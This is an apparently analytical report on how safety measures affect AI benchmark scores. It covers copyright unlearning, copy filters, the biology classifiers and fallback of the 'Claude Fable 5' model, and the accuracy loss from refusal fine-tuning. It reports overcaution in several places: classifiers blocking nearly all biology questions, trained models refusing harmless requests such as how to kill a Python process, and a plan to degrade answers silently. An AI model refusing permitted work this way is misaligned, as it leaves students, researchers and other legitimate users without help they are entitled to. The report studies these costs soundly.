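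### Unlearning characters and logos in vision-language models

*Erase Persona, Forget Lore* (Kwon, Yun and Kim, 2026) introduces CoVUBench, a benchmark for unlearning copyrighted visual content in vision-language models. It covers characters and logos rather than pages of text. To avoid using real copyrighted works, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent 20 works, each with details such as a personality, a special ability and a home world. An image generator then drew each one in different scenes and forms, such as an action figure or on a T-shirt. The team checked the results against trademark databases and with reverse image search. The dataset has 2,420 question-answer pairs.

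They first trained two models, LLaVA-Phi-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, until both had memorised the invented works almost perfectly. Then they applied five unlearning methods to 5% of the training data. Four of these resemble those that Wei and colleagues tested. The fifth, negative preference optimisation, makes the original answers less likely without training the model to refuse.

The two measures of forgetting in the table below give the percentage of key terms missing from the model's answers, first for the questions used in unlearning and then for new questions and images about the same works. Fluency is the overlap between the model's answers and reference answers about works it should still know, and specificity is the share of key terms it gets right for those works. The last column is the average of accuracy on MMBench and on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't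 in the image.

| Method, on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Forgetting | Forgetting, new questions | Fluency | Specificity | MMBench and POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 82.1 | 86.4 | 50.5 | 93.6 | 74.5 |
| Gradient difference | 7.5 | 10.7 | 53.8 | 98.5 | 78.2 |
| KL regularisation | 72.1 | 73.1 | 51.6 | 95.1 | 74.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 11.3 | 10.2 | 72.0 | 98.5 | 79.5 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 42.5 | 39.2 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 78.3 |

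Before unlearning, this model had a fluency score of 78.2 and an average of 73.6 on MMBench and POPE. Gradient ascent erased most of the target works but cut fluency by more than a third. The average on the two general benchmarks rose by a point, so someone who checked only those would have missed the damage.

All five methods raised that average, and direct preference optimisation raised it by six points. Unlearning an invented character shouldn't make a model better at unrelated tasks such as counting apples. The first round of training may have damaged the model's general skills, and the second may have repaired some of that damage. If so, the comparison hides part of the loss in general skills, because its baseline is an already damaged model.

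The smaller model changed less. Its general average moved by at most half a point, and its fluency fell from 76.6 to between 73.0 and 74.9. However, no method erased half of the key terms from its answers to the original questions. When the team raised the share of data to be forgotten from 5% to 20%, gradient ascent, KL regularisation and negative preference optimisation erased the target works completely, but fluency and specificity fell to zero.

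Kwon and colleagues count gradient difference among the methods that preserve usefulness, which is hard to reconcile with its fluency of 53.8 on the larger model. They also argue that gradient difference and direct preference optimisation teach the model a superficial refusal, citing high scores on a measure of the difference in meaning between the model's answers and the correct ones. But a model that refused would leave out the key terms, and these models still gave about 90% of them. The high scores would make more sense if they measured similarity instead of difference.

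### Tasks that require exact copying

A filter against copying should do the most harm where the right answer is a copy. A model can summarize an article correctly in other words, but in a transcription every changed word is an error, so the filter can only reduce copying by making the answer worse. This is the intended result for a protected novel, but it also harms a company that wants to transcribe a contract it wrote itself, if the contract shares standard clauses with a blocked text.

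In these results, MemFree lowers scores more when the right answer overlaps more with the blocked text. The following scores come from another of Wei and colleagues' tests, in which the model reads the article in its prompt, much as a vision-language model reads a photographed page. Each cell gives the score without the filter, then with it.

| Model | MMLU | Facts in other articles | Facts in blocked articles |
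|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2, 48.2 | 55.8, 53.9 | 53.9, 47.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 61.9, 61.9 | 62.4, 60.1 | 59.5, 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.1, 68.1 | 64.5, 61.8 | 62.9, 55.9 |

None of the three models lost points on MMLU, but each lost about seven or eight on blocked articles and two or three on other articles. Each loss on the other articles is within the margin of error, but the losses rank in the same order for all three models. The questions about blocked articles require only short facts, so scores on full transcription would presumably fall much more.

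The results also depend on the length of the sequences the filter blocks. The 7B result is for sequences of six. When Wei and colleagues raised the length to 24, the score for facts in blocked articles returned to 53.9, but the win rate against copying fell from 63% to 43%.

Companies already use filters of this kind. GitHub's 2023 documentation for Copilot, its programming assistant, describes an optional filter that compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with public code, and hides the suggestion if there is a match or near match. The documentation for Google's Gemini interface lists "RECITATION" as one of the reasons a model may stop writing. According to *finishReason property*, a page about a client library for the interface, this means the response "was flagged for unauthorized citations".

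Neither Gemini page gives a block rate for transcription or any other task. A tester could measure one fairly easily, because the interface returns the reason each response ended. Counting the responses stopped for recitation would also put an upper limit on how much those stops could have changed a score.

On the four standard benchmarks, that number would probably be small, because most questions need only a letter, a number or a short list as an answer. Some MMBench questions test reading, but the model only has to choose the right option. A model may quote text from the image while it reasons, but the scoring doesn't require it to. Only MM-Vet's open-ended questions allow a long transcription, and many of them test other skills.

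A company can therefore learn little about document work from CopyGuard's nearly unchanged scores on these benchmarks. It would learn more by having the model transcribe a few hundred scanned letters, contracts and manuals that its customers have the right to copy, then comparing the transcriptions with the originals character by character.

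## Claude Fable 5: one model with and without safety classifiers

A filter can change a benchmark score far more than a copyright guardrail does when much of the benchmark covers the filtered topic. The clearest example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 with filters for biology and chemistry, among other topics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 93% when a second model answered the questions the filters blocked, and 56% when the tester counted those questions as wrong.

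Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use. Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's filters and is available only to a few vetted partners. Comparing the two is a nearly ideal test of a guardrail, but most independent testers had no access to Mythos 5 and had to infer the filters' effect from Fable 5 alone.

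### What happens to a flagged request

The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for certain topics in what users ask and what the model writes. Anthropic writes rules for what a classifier should block and allow, produces training examples from those rules, and trains the classifier on them. Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building the most advanced language models, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model.

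In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an older, less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the app tells the user about the switch. Developers who use Fable 5 through the programming interface (API) get a refusal by default, with a code for the reason, but they can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

Most evaluators use the API, so they have to choose how to treat a refusal. They can count it as wrong, which makes accuracy on flagged questions zero, or they can fall back to Opus 4.8, which may answer those questions nearly as accurately as the unfiltered model.

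### The GPQA result

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, found so many refusals in biology and cybersecurity that it ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a GPQA Diamond score of 93.18% with this fallback. Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. This lowered Fable 5's GPQA score to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

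The two scores imply that Fable 5 refused between 38% and 44% of the questions in GPQA Diamond. The benchmark has 198 questions, so 55.56% is 110 correct answers from Fable 5 itself. The gap of 37.6 points is about 75 questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 refused at least 75. It can't have refused more than 88, because it answered the other 110 correctly.

A single estimate needs one more assumption, that the answers were equally accurate on refused and unrefused questions. The share that Fable 5 answered itself is then

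55.56 / 93.18 ≈ 0.596

which leaves about 40%, or 80 questions, for the classifiers. All this supposes that both scores come from the same responses. The higher score is presumably an average over several runs, since 93.18% of 198 is 184.5, so the count may have varied a little from run to run.

The share is so large because Fable 5's classifiers were built to react to two of the three subjects in GPQA Diamond. The benchmark covers biology, chemistry and physics, according to the benchmark listing CodeSOTA. Anthropic has since said that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

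Almost none of the 38-point gap reflects a loss of knowledge. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on the same 198 questions in Anthropic's test, so the underlying model could probably have answered nearly all the questions that Fable 5 refused. With fallback, Fable 5 scored 0.9 points lower than Mythos 5. That difference is about two questions, and the two scores come from different testers, so it may well be noise.

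Taking 80 as the number of refusals, a tester could report any of these scores for Fable 5:

| Treatment of the refused questions | GPQA score |
|---|---|
| Use the answers from Opus 4.8 | 93.2% |
| Leave them out | about 93% |
| Give a quarter of a mark, as for a random guess among four options | about 66% |
| Count them as wrong | 55.6% |

The bottom row is the most accurate for a biology student whose questions Fable 5 keeps refusing. Someone using the app would get results close to the top row, although much of that score comes from Opus 4.8.

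### Why most other scores hardly moved

The same change of rule lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, the company's overall measure, only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI's tests are largely about finance, law and programming, and a question about a company's accounts contains no biology for a classifier to flag. The small change doesn't prove that refusals were rare, because a refused task that Opus 4.8 also fails counts as a failure under both rules.

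Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, did count how often the classifiers triggered. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and most of these were science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, and only 2% on GDPval-AA, which consists of office work and similar professional tasks.

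On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53% with fallback. It refused 9% of the questions, so a strict rule that counts refusals as wrong could lower its score by at most 9 points. The drop would probably be about 4 points, because Opus 4.8, which answered the refused questions, scores a little under 46% on this test. This assumes Opus 4.8 did equally well on the refused questions. Each refusal on GPQA loses nearly a full mark because these models get almost every question right, whereas on a harder test they would have gotten many of the refused questions wrong anyway.

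When a fallback model answers the flagged questions, the drop in score depends on how much weaker the fallback model is. Anthropic's results summary gives scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on four tests.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software problems) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
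| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |

Terminal-Bench is the only benchmark with a noticeable difference. The classifiers interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over from there. If this caused the whole loss of 3.7 points, the success rate on the interrupted attempts fell by 3.7 / 0.209, or about 18 points. That is much more than the overall gap of 5.3 points between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The newer model's advantage may be greatest on the flagged tasks, or taking over a half-finished task may be harder than starting afresh. Chance may also explain some of the loss, since the benchmark has only 89 different tasks.

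Anthropic reported a GPQA score only for Mythos 5. It labels each result with the configuration it tested, which is fair, but a customer comparing public models on science would have found a score for a system they couldn't use. Anthropic also left Fable 5 out of ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that task.

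### Image benchmarks

Vals AI lists MMMU among the four tests that fallback affected most, along with GPQA, Terminal-Bench and MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The MMMU score of 89.31% matches the score on Vals AI's leaderboard for MMMU-Pro, for which the company uses about 1,700 questions with four options each. The questions cover subjects including science, health and medicine, so one about a microscope image or a molecule's structure could easily set off a classifier designed to block most biology and chemistry.

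Vals AI gives neither the number of fallbacks on this test nor a score with refusals counted as wrong, but its published figures allow a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 alone scored 86.59%, 2.7 points less than Fable 5 with fallback. If the classifiers flagged a fifth of the questions, and these were no harder than the rest, the unfiltered model would have scored about 90.0%. Fallback would then have lowered the score by 0.7 points, less than the standard error of about one point that Vals AI reports. Counting the refusals as wrong would have lowered it by a further 17 points.

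A customer who uses the API without fallback could therefore lose a good part of the model's ability to answer questions about images, even though the model ranks near the top of the leaderboard. The figure of one fifth is only an illustration, and the real share may be much lower. On OSWorld-Verified, where the model works from screenshots, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 got the same score.

### Anthropic's reasons and the testers' objections

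Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company chose such broad filters. The model can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and harmful requests can look like ordinary research. For example, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure. A classifier needs time and testing to learn to distinguish such research from misuse. Instead of holding the model back for weeks or months, Anthropic released it to everyone and sent nearly all biology questions to a weaker model, because it considered misuse in biology potentially catastrophic. It acknowledged that this would frustrate legitimate users.

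Anthropic put the average share of sessions with a fallback at under 5%. This is compatible with the 40% rate on GPQA because few users regularly ask graduate-level chemistry questions. The average covers all users, so a virologist may see a fallback in almost every session even though a programmer who builds websites may never see one.

A score for "Fable 5" could describe several different systems, which made testing difficult. Artificial Analysis included the answers from Opus 4.8 and published a blended score. Vals AI published scores under both rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so finding out which model had done the work meant searching the logs.

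On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Where Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5, the pass rate was 17.6%, and the composite for both groups was 22.0%. The Batch also gives a refusal rate of about 35%, which doesn't fit these figures. If Opus 4.8 had taken over 35% of the tasks, the composite would be 21.0%. A composite of 22.0% implies that it took over about 15%. The two shares may refer to different sets of tasks.

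The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5. Anthropic required the model's users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to share its private questions.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that the safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. It says the public can't use the model that is scored without classifiers, while the version with them is a "moving target" because Anthropic can adjust them at any time. The second point is a good one, and testers can address it only by dating each result and rerunning the test after every change. But "impossible" goes too far. Fable 5 is the same as the unfiltered model on a test where the classifiers never trigger, and Anthropic's paired scores measure the difference on four other tests.

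### How the safeguards changed

Anthropic made the first change within two days. It had originally planned to make Fable 5's answers worse, without telling the user, when a request seemed to be about developing advanced language models. After researchers protested, the company switched to a visible fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The original plan would have caused testers more trouble than refusals do, because it altered the model's capabilities while it was running, and a score could have fallen without any refusals to count.

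That article also reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered the fallback the day after the model's release. When the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

By mid-June Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5. AINauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* attributes the suspension to US export controls and reports that the model returned with stricter filters for programming and cybersecurity. It also mentions a drop of about 10 points on one benchmark since June. The figure is weak evidence because this short news digest doesn't include the underlying scores, but a drop would be unsurprising if more programming tasks went to Opus 4.8.

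On 7 August, Anthropic announced that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now help with most everyday health questions, such as interpreting lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

If refusals on GPQA had fallen by the same 85%, about 12 would remain, and the strict score would rise from 56% to roughly 88%. The true improvement is probably smaller, because some of the refusals must have concerned chemistry, and graduate-level questions are closer to what Anthropic still blocks. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, scored 93.43% on GPQA with fallback, practically the same as Fable 5 in June. That score doesn't show how far refusals fell, because it would have been about the same whether the classifiers had flagged ten questions or eighty.

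For Fable 5.1, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports what happens if every task that involved a fallback counts as a failure.

| Test | Tasks with fallback | Score with fallback | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02 | 79.03 |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90 | 10.69 |
| Legal Research Bench | not given | 55.29 | 54.33 |
| Vals Index | not given | 67.87 | 66.85 |

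SRE Bench is named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. The classifiers interrupted three quarters of its tasks. The percentages correspond to 60 successes. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 uninterrupted tasks (42%) without help, and 32 of the 195 interrupted tasks (16%) succeeded. A tester who left out the interrupted tasks would report 42%, almost twice the official score. These numbers don't show how Fable 5.1 would have done on the interrupted tasks by itself, and those tasks may be harder.

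In September, Artificial Analysis found that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens (the pieces of words in which models write) in its tests of Fable 5.1. June's 8% was a share of tasks. A few long programming tasks can produce more tokens than hundreds of short science questions, so the two figures don't show whether fallbacks became rarer.

Fable 5.1 remained largely unusable for professional biology. LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, ran the model on its own benchmarks on the day of release, and on one of them the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio saw better reasoning than in Opus 5 on some of the tasks Fable 5.1 completed, but considered a numerical comparison difficult with so few completed.

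Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. A long task gives the classifiers many chances to trigger, so a refusal rate measured on short exam questions is a poor guide to the rate on a long analysis. The refusal rate also depended on the program used to run the model. On one benchmark of biological data, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in one program and 16.8% in another.

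## Safety training of text reasoning models: the "Safety Tax" experiment

Unlike the filters around Claude Fable 5, safety training changes a model's weights, and the model can lose much of its ability in maths and science. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that popularised the phrase, measured this loss in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

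### Two stages of training

The experiment imitates how developers make a safe reasoning model. They first train a general language model to reason at length, then train it to refuse harmful requests. Huang and colleagues skipped the first step by downloading three existing reasoning models, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B, which all come from the same general model, Qwen-32B-Instruct.

The second stage used two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful requests and suitable responses. In DirectRefusal, which the researchers built, the reasoning before every refusal is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" The other dataset is a sample from SafeChain, where the reasoning is long and specific to the request. In one example, several paragraphs of reasoning cover why it would be wrong to reveal classified information about FBI investigations. The researchers made five training passes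 through each dataset, using full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the model.

"Safety Tax" measured accuracy on AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American school maths competition), GPQA and MATH-500 (500 maths problems). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully, as judged by another model. These are the results for s1.1-32B.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful score |
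|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| Reasoning model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, to below the general model's score before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and only halved the harmful score.

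For the other two models, the paper gives accuracy on GPQA alone. Each cell shows the GPQA score, then the harmful score.

| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek32B | 55.56, 50.70 | 40.40, 6.30 | 54.55, 42.10 |
| LIMO32B | 49.49, 29.50 | 34.85, 1.20 | 41.41, 30.50 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable in this pipeline. With SafeChain, LIMO32B got worse on both, losing eight points on GPQA while its harmful score rose slightly.

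### Which losses exceed noise

The GPQA scores are consistent with single runs on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, which would mean s1.1-32B got 116 right before DirectRefusal and 70 after it. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed between right and wrong, but the scores limit that number. The drop would be least significant if the model got all 116 of those questions wrong afterward and 70 others right, and even then McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.001. The same worst-case calculation gives p-values below 0.04 for the other two models, so chance changes in individual answers can't plausibly explain any of the three losses.

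The SafeChain results are more mixed. On MATH-500, s1.1-32B had a net loss of 21 correct answers, which is significant unless it also fixed nearly every problem it had missed before. Its net loss of 14 on GPQA is significant only if about 42 or fewer answers changed between right and wrong, and its net loss of three on AIME can't be significant. DeepSeek32B had a net loss of two on GPQA, which could easily be noise.

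These tests don't cover variation between training runs, and Huang and colleagues report only one run per condition. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training of s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal. The loss on GPQA was almost the same, 24.7 points compared with 23.2, but the loss on MATH-500 was 18.2 points instead of 42.8. The tax is real for this model and dataset, but its size evidently depends on details of the training or testing.

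### Why refusals might damage reasoning

Huang and colleagues only conjecture about the cause, suggesting that safety data does less damage when it resembles the model's own output. DeepSeek32B lost the least from training on SafeChain, whose responses came from a related model.

Later work suggests a fuller explanation. Fine-tuning makes the training text more probable, and in all 1,000 DirectRefusal examples, each used five times, the reasoning stops after one sentence without working through a problem. Full fine-tuning can also alter weights that the model needs for maths, and the training data contains no maths problems to correct changes that make the model worse at them.

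Xie and colleagues tested the first part on a smaller model, s1.1-7B. As they raised the number of refusals from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, and the model's answers to maths problems grew less like the original model's. They also had the model rewrite the DirectRefusal data in its own words, then trained it on the result. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 57.8% before safety training, 18.5% after training on the original data and 48.7% after training on the rewritten data. The share of safe responses was 99.5% with the original data and 96.3% with the rewritten data.

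Short reasoning can't be the whole cause, because training on R1-ACT, a dataset whose responses assess each request in several steps, lowered the same model's average to 21.1%. A mismatch between the training text and the model's usual writing explains this drop better.

Some of the lost accuracy may also come from refusals. After DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B answered only 49.8% of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Xie and colleagues found that the model kept repeating phrases from the training data, which they say is why its maths answers shared so few words with the original model's. If they are right, the model refused some maths problems it might still have solved. Neither paper separates refused problems from failed ones.

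Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested the second part, the role of the weights. They kept the DirectRefusal data but replaced full fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains a small addition to it:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) × *B* × *A*

Here *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, and α sets the size of the change. When *r* is 1, the change to each matrix can follow only one direction. In full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model, the changes in most layers had a stable rank of about 40 to 100, which roughly means they spread over that many directions.

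LoRA with *r* = 1 made three reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their accuracy close to the original. Some scores dropped slightly and others rose. Training on the same refusals can therefore reduce accuracy much less if the weight changes are more restricted.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analysed a simplified linear model, in which the damage to the old skill is at most proportional to

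(*r* − *r*(safety)) / *d*(old skill)

where *r*(safety) is the rank that the safety task needs and *d* measures how many directions the old skill occupies. A complex skill such as reasoning should then tolerate a small surplus in *r*. LoRA did not give a good trade-off on a small model without reasoning training, which fits the theory if following instructions occupies fewer directions than reasoning. They infer this from intuition and did not measure it.

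A low safety tax under LoRA can also mean that the safety training had little effect. When Xie and colleagues used a memory-saving form of LoRA on the original DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B kept its accuracy, but its scores on three safety tests were the same as before training.

### Safety data from the model itself

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) train a model only on its own responses. For harmful requests, they tell the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse, then record its reasoning and answer. For harmless requests, they record its normal answers. A safety classifier removes unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest without the instruction to refuse.

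ThinkSafe with LoRA changed average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks by between −1.0 and +3.5 points across seven models. The largest gain came mostly from AIME's 30 problems, so it is weak evidence that ThinkSafe improves reasoning. Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 38.2% to 9.6%.

Two further experiments support the refusal-data explanation. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model became less safe and its accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1%. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on data from a DeepSeek model of similar size, its accuracy fell by 22.6 points. That data included reasoning, so the mismatch again seems to matter more than the length. Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, found that safety data from another model also shifts the weights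 and outputs of models that read images.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, repeated ThinkSafe with full fine-tuning, and the safety tax returned. They attribute this to fixed training examples, which the model must imitate word for word even as its own behaviour changes. In their method, OPSA, the model generates new answers throughout training. A frozen copy of the model, given an added safety instruction, supplies probabilities for each next word. Training moves the model's own probabilities towards these, so little changes where the two already agree.

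The table gives the change in average accuracy, in points. The two papers average over somewhat different benchmarks, so the first column is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Model | ThinkSafe with LoRA | ThinkSafe, full fine-tuning | OPSA, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.0 | −7.4 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.5 | −3.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.3 | −0.7 | +2.5 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | +3.5 | −3.6 | −0.3 |
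| R1-Distill-8B | −0.1 | −1.9 | −1.2 |

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy more than LoRA did, but it also made the models safer. With ThinkSafe, the smallest model answered 40% of HarmBench requests harmfully after LoRA, but only 8% after full fine-tuning. Accuracy and safety seem to trade off, but the trade-off is not fixed, because OPSA reduced harmful answers to 4% and lost half as much accuracy.

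### AdvChain's small differences

In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to recover from mistakes in their own reasoning. In 800 of their 1,000 examples, the reasoning drifts towards helping with a harmful request and is then corrected. In the other 200, it moves towards refusing a harmless request before changing course. Like Huang and colleagues, they used full fine-tuning with five passes through the data, but accuracy barely changed.

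| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 92.80 → 93.40 | 51.30 → 49.33 | 37.60 → 36.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.00 → 96.20 | 71.35 → 69.50 | 53.03 → 52.40 |

None of the six differences clearly exceeds noise. The MATH-500 scores changed by three and four problems, and a net change of fewer than six problems can't be significant. The AIME scores must be averages over several runs, because 51.3% of 30 problems isn't a whole number. If the problems' difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, distinguishing a two-point drop from prediction noise would take about 110 runs of each model. The larger drop on LiveCodeBench could be significant only if the test had at least 545 problems and no answer improved.

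Five of the six scores fell, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.22). The results rule out a collapse like the one after DirectRefusal, but not a loss of a point or two. The comparison also has no accuracy scores for models trained on ordinary refusals, so it can't show that the corrections in the data protected the models.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

The strongest claim to have removed the tax comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who use reinforcement learning instead of imitation. At each step they calculate one direction of change that would improve safety, *g*(s), and another that would improve reasoning, *g*(r). If the two conflict, so that their inner product is negative, they remove the conflicting part:

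*g*(s) − (⟨*g*(s), *g*(r)⟩ / ‖*g*(r)‖²) × *g*(r)

For a very small step, the corrected safety update can't reduce the reasoning objective. Real steps have a finite size, so some reductions can still accumulate, and the training problems may not represent every skill.

Average accuracy changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. But the 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The scores are consistent with a set of 166 problems, which would make the net loss ten correct answers. That loss is statistically significant only if no more than 20 answers changed between right and wrong. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.63% to 85.29% on MMLU. If Sun and colleagues used all of the roughly 14,000 questions, the net loss is almost 190 correct answers, too many to attribute to chance.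 Their statement that the method works "without compromising general reasoning capabilities" is therefore too strong, although a loss of 1.3 points is tiny compared with one of 30.9 points.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) made a 3-billion-parameter model safer using only 30 training prompts and a penalty for moving far from its original weights. The model largely kept its maths accuracy, but they leave open whether the method works more widely. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss is unavoidable. That seems right, since the losses in these experiments range from undetectable to most of a model's accuracy, depending on the data and training method.

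### Why the result doesn't carry over to a guardrail

In all these experiments, the loss comes from changes to the model's weights, which a guardrail like CopyGuard does not alter. After safety training, s1.1-32B answered 46 fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly. To cause the same loss, a guardrail would have to intervene on at least 46 questions (23%), and its log would record every intervention.

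A company that trains its model to refuse requests to copy protected material, instead of adding a separate check around the model, faces the risk that Huang and colleagues found. It would need to test the model on maths, science and programming as well as document work, even though none of those tasks involves copyright.

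## Safety methods for vision-language models: benchmark scores and over-refusal

Safety training can also make a vision-language model less useful, but the model's average benchmark score often doesn't show it. In most of the studies below, the average changes by only a few points, far less than the 30.9 points Huang and colleagues measured in a text model. The same training can still make a model refuse most harmless requests that look sensitive, and standard benchmarks contain few such requests.

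### VLGuard and its claim of almost no cost

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, introduced VLGuard, which they describe as the first public safety training set for vision-language models. They found that language models become less cautious when trained to read images. Of the 200 unsafe requests in XSTest, which also contains 250 harmless ones, the language model Vicuna-7B answered 9.5%. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which adds image training to Vicuna, answered 26.5%. A classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as unsafe, but retraining without them lowered LLaVA's rate only to 22.5%.

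The VLGuard training set has 2,000 images, about half of them harmful, such as hateful memes and deceptive advertisements. For each harmful image, GPT-4 wrote a request and a refusal that explains the problem. For each harmless image, it wrote one harmless request and one harmful request. For example, for a photo of a woman listening to a musician, the sample responses answer a question about what her expression suggests but decline a request for personal details about the people in the photo.

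Developers can continue training a finished model on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples (post-hoc training), which takes less than an hour on two GPUs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They can instead mix VLGuard into the model's original training data, where it makes up 0.3% of the total for LLaVA. After post-hoc training, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 0.9% of harmful requests about harmless images, down from 87.5%.

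The claim of almost no loss of performance rests on scores like the ones below. ScienceQA contains multiple-choice questions from school science, and VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own photos. Each cell gives the original score, then the score after post-hoc training, then the score after mixed training.

| Model | ScienceQA | VizWiz | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.7, 67.9, 68.5 | 55.2, 57.8, 56.8 | 36.5, 36.4, 37.7 |
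| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 71.6, 70.8, 71.5 | 57.5, 57.6, 59.1 | 44.7, 44.8, 46.5 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 57.1, 57.6, 59.4 | 53.6, 54.7, 54.2 | 41.4, 41.4, 41.7 |

The largest loss is 0.8 points. Human evaluators also compared the model's answers from before and after training on 30 harmless requests, and preferred the trained model's answer 42% to 55% of the time. Zong and colleagues list MMBench and MM-Vet among their tests, but their score breakdown omits both.

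The same paper contains evidence of a cost that these scores don't capture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2% of XSTest's harmless questions before training and 80.8% afterwards, so it newly refused a net 26 of 250. One harmless question of this type asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The effect was much larger when the team left out the 5,000 ordinary examples:

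| Training data | Average of ScienceQA and VizWiz | Harmless XSTest questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.4 | 91.2 |
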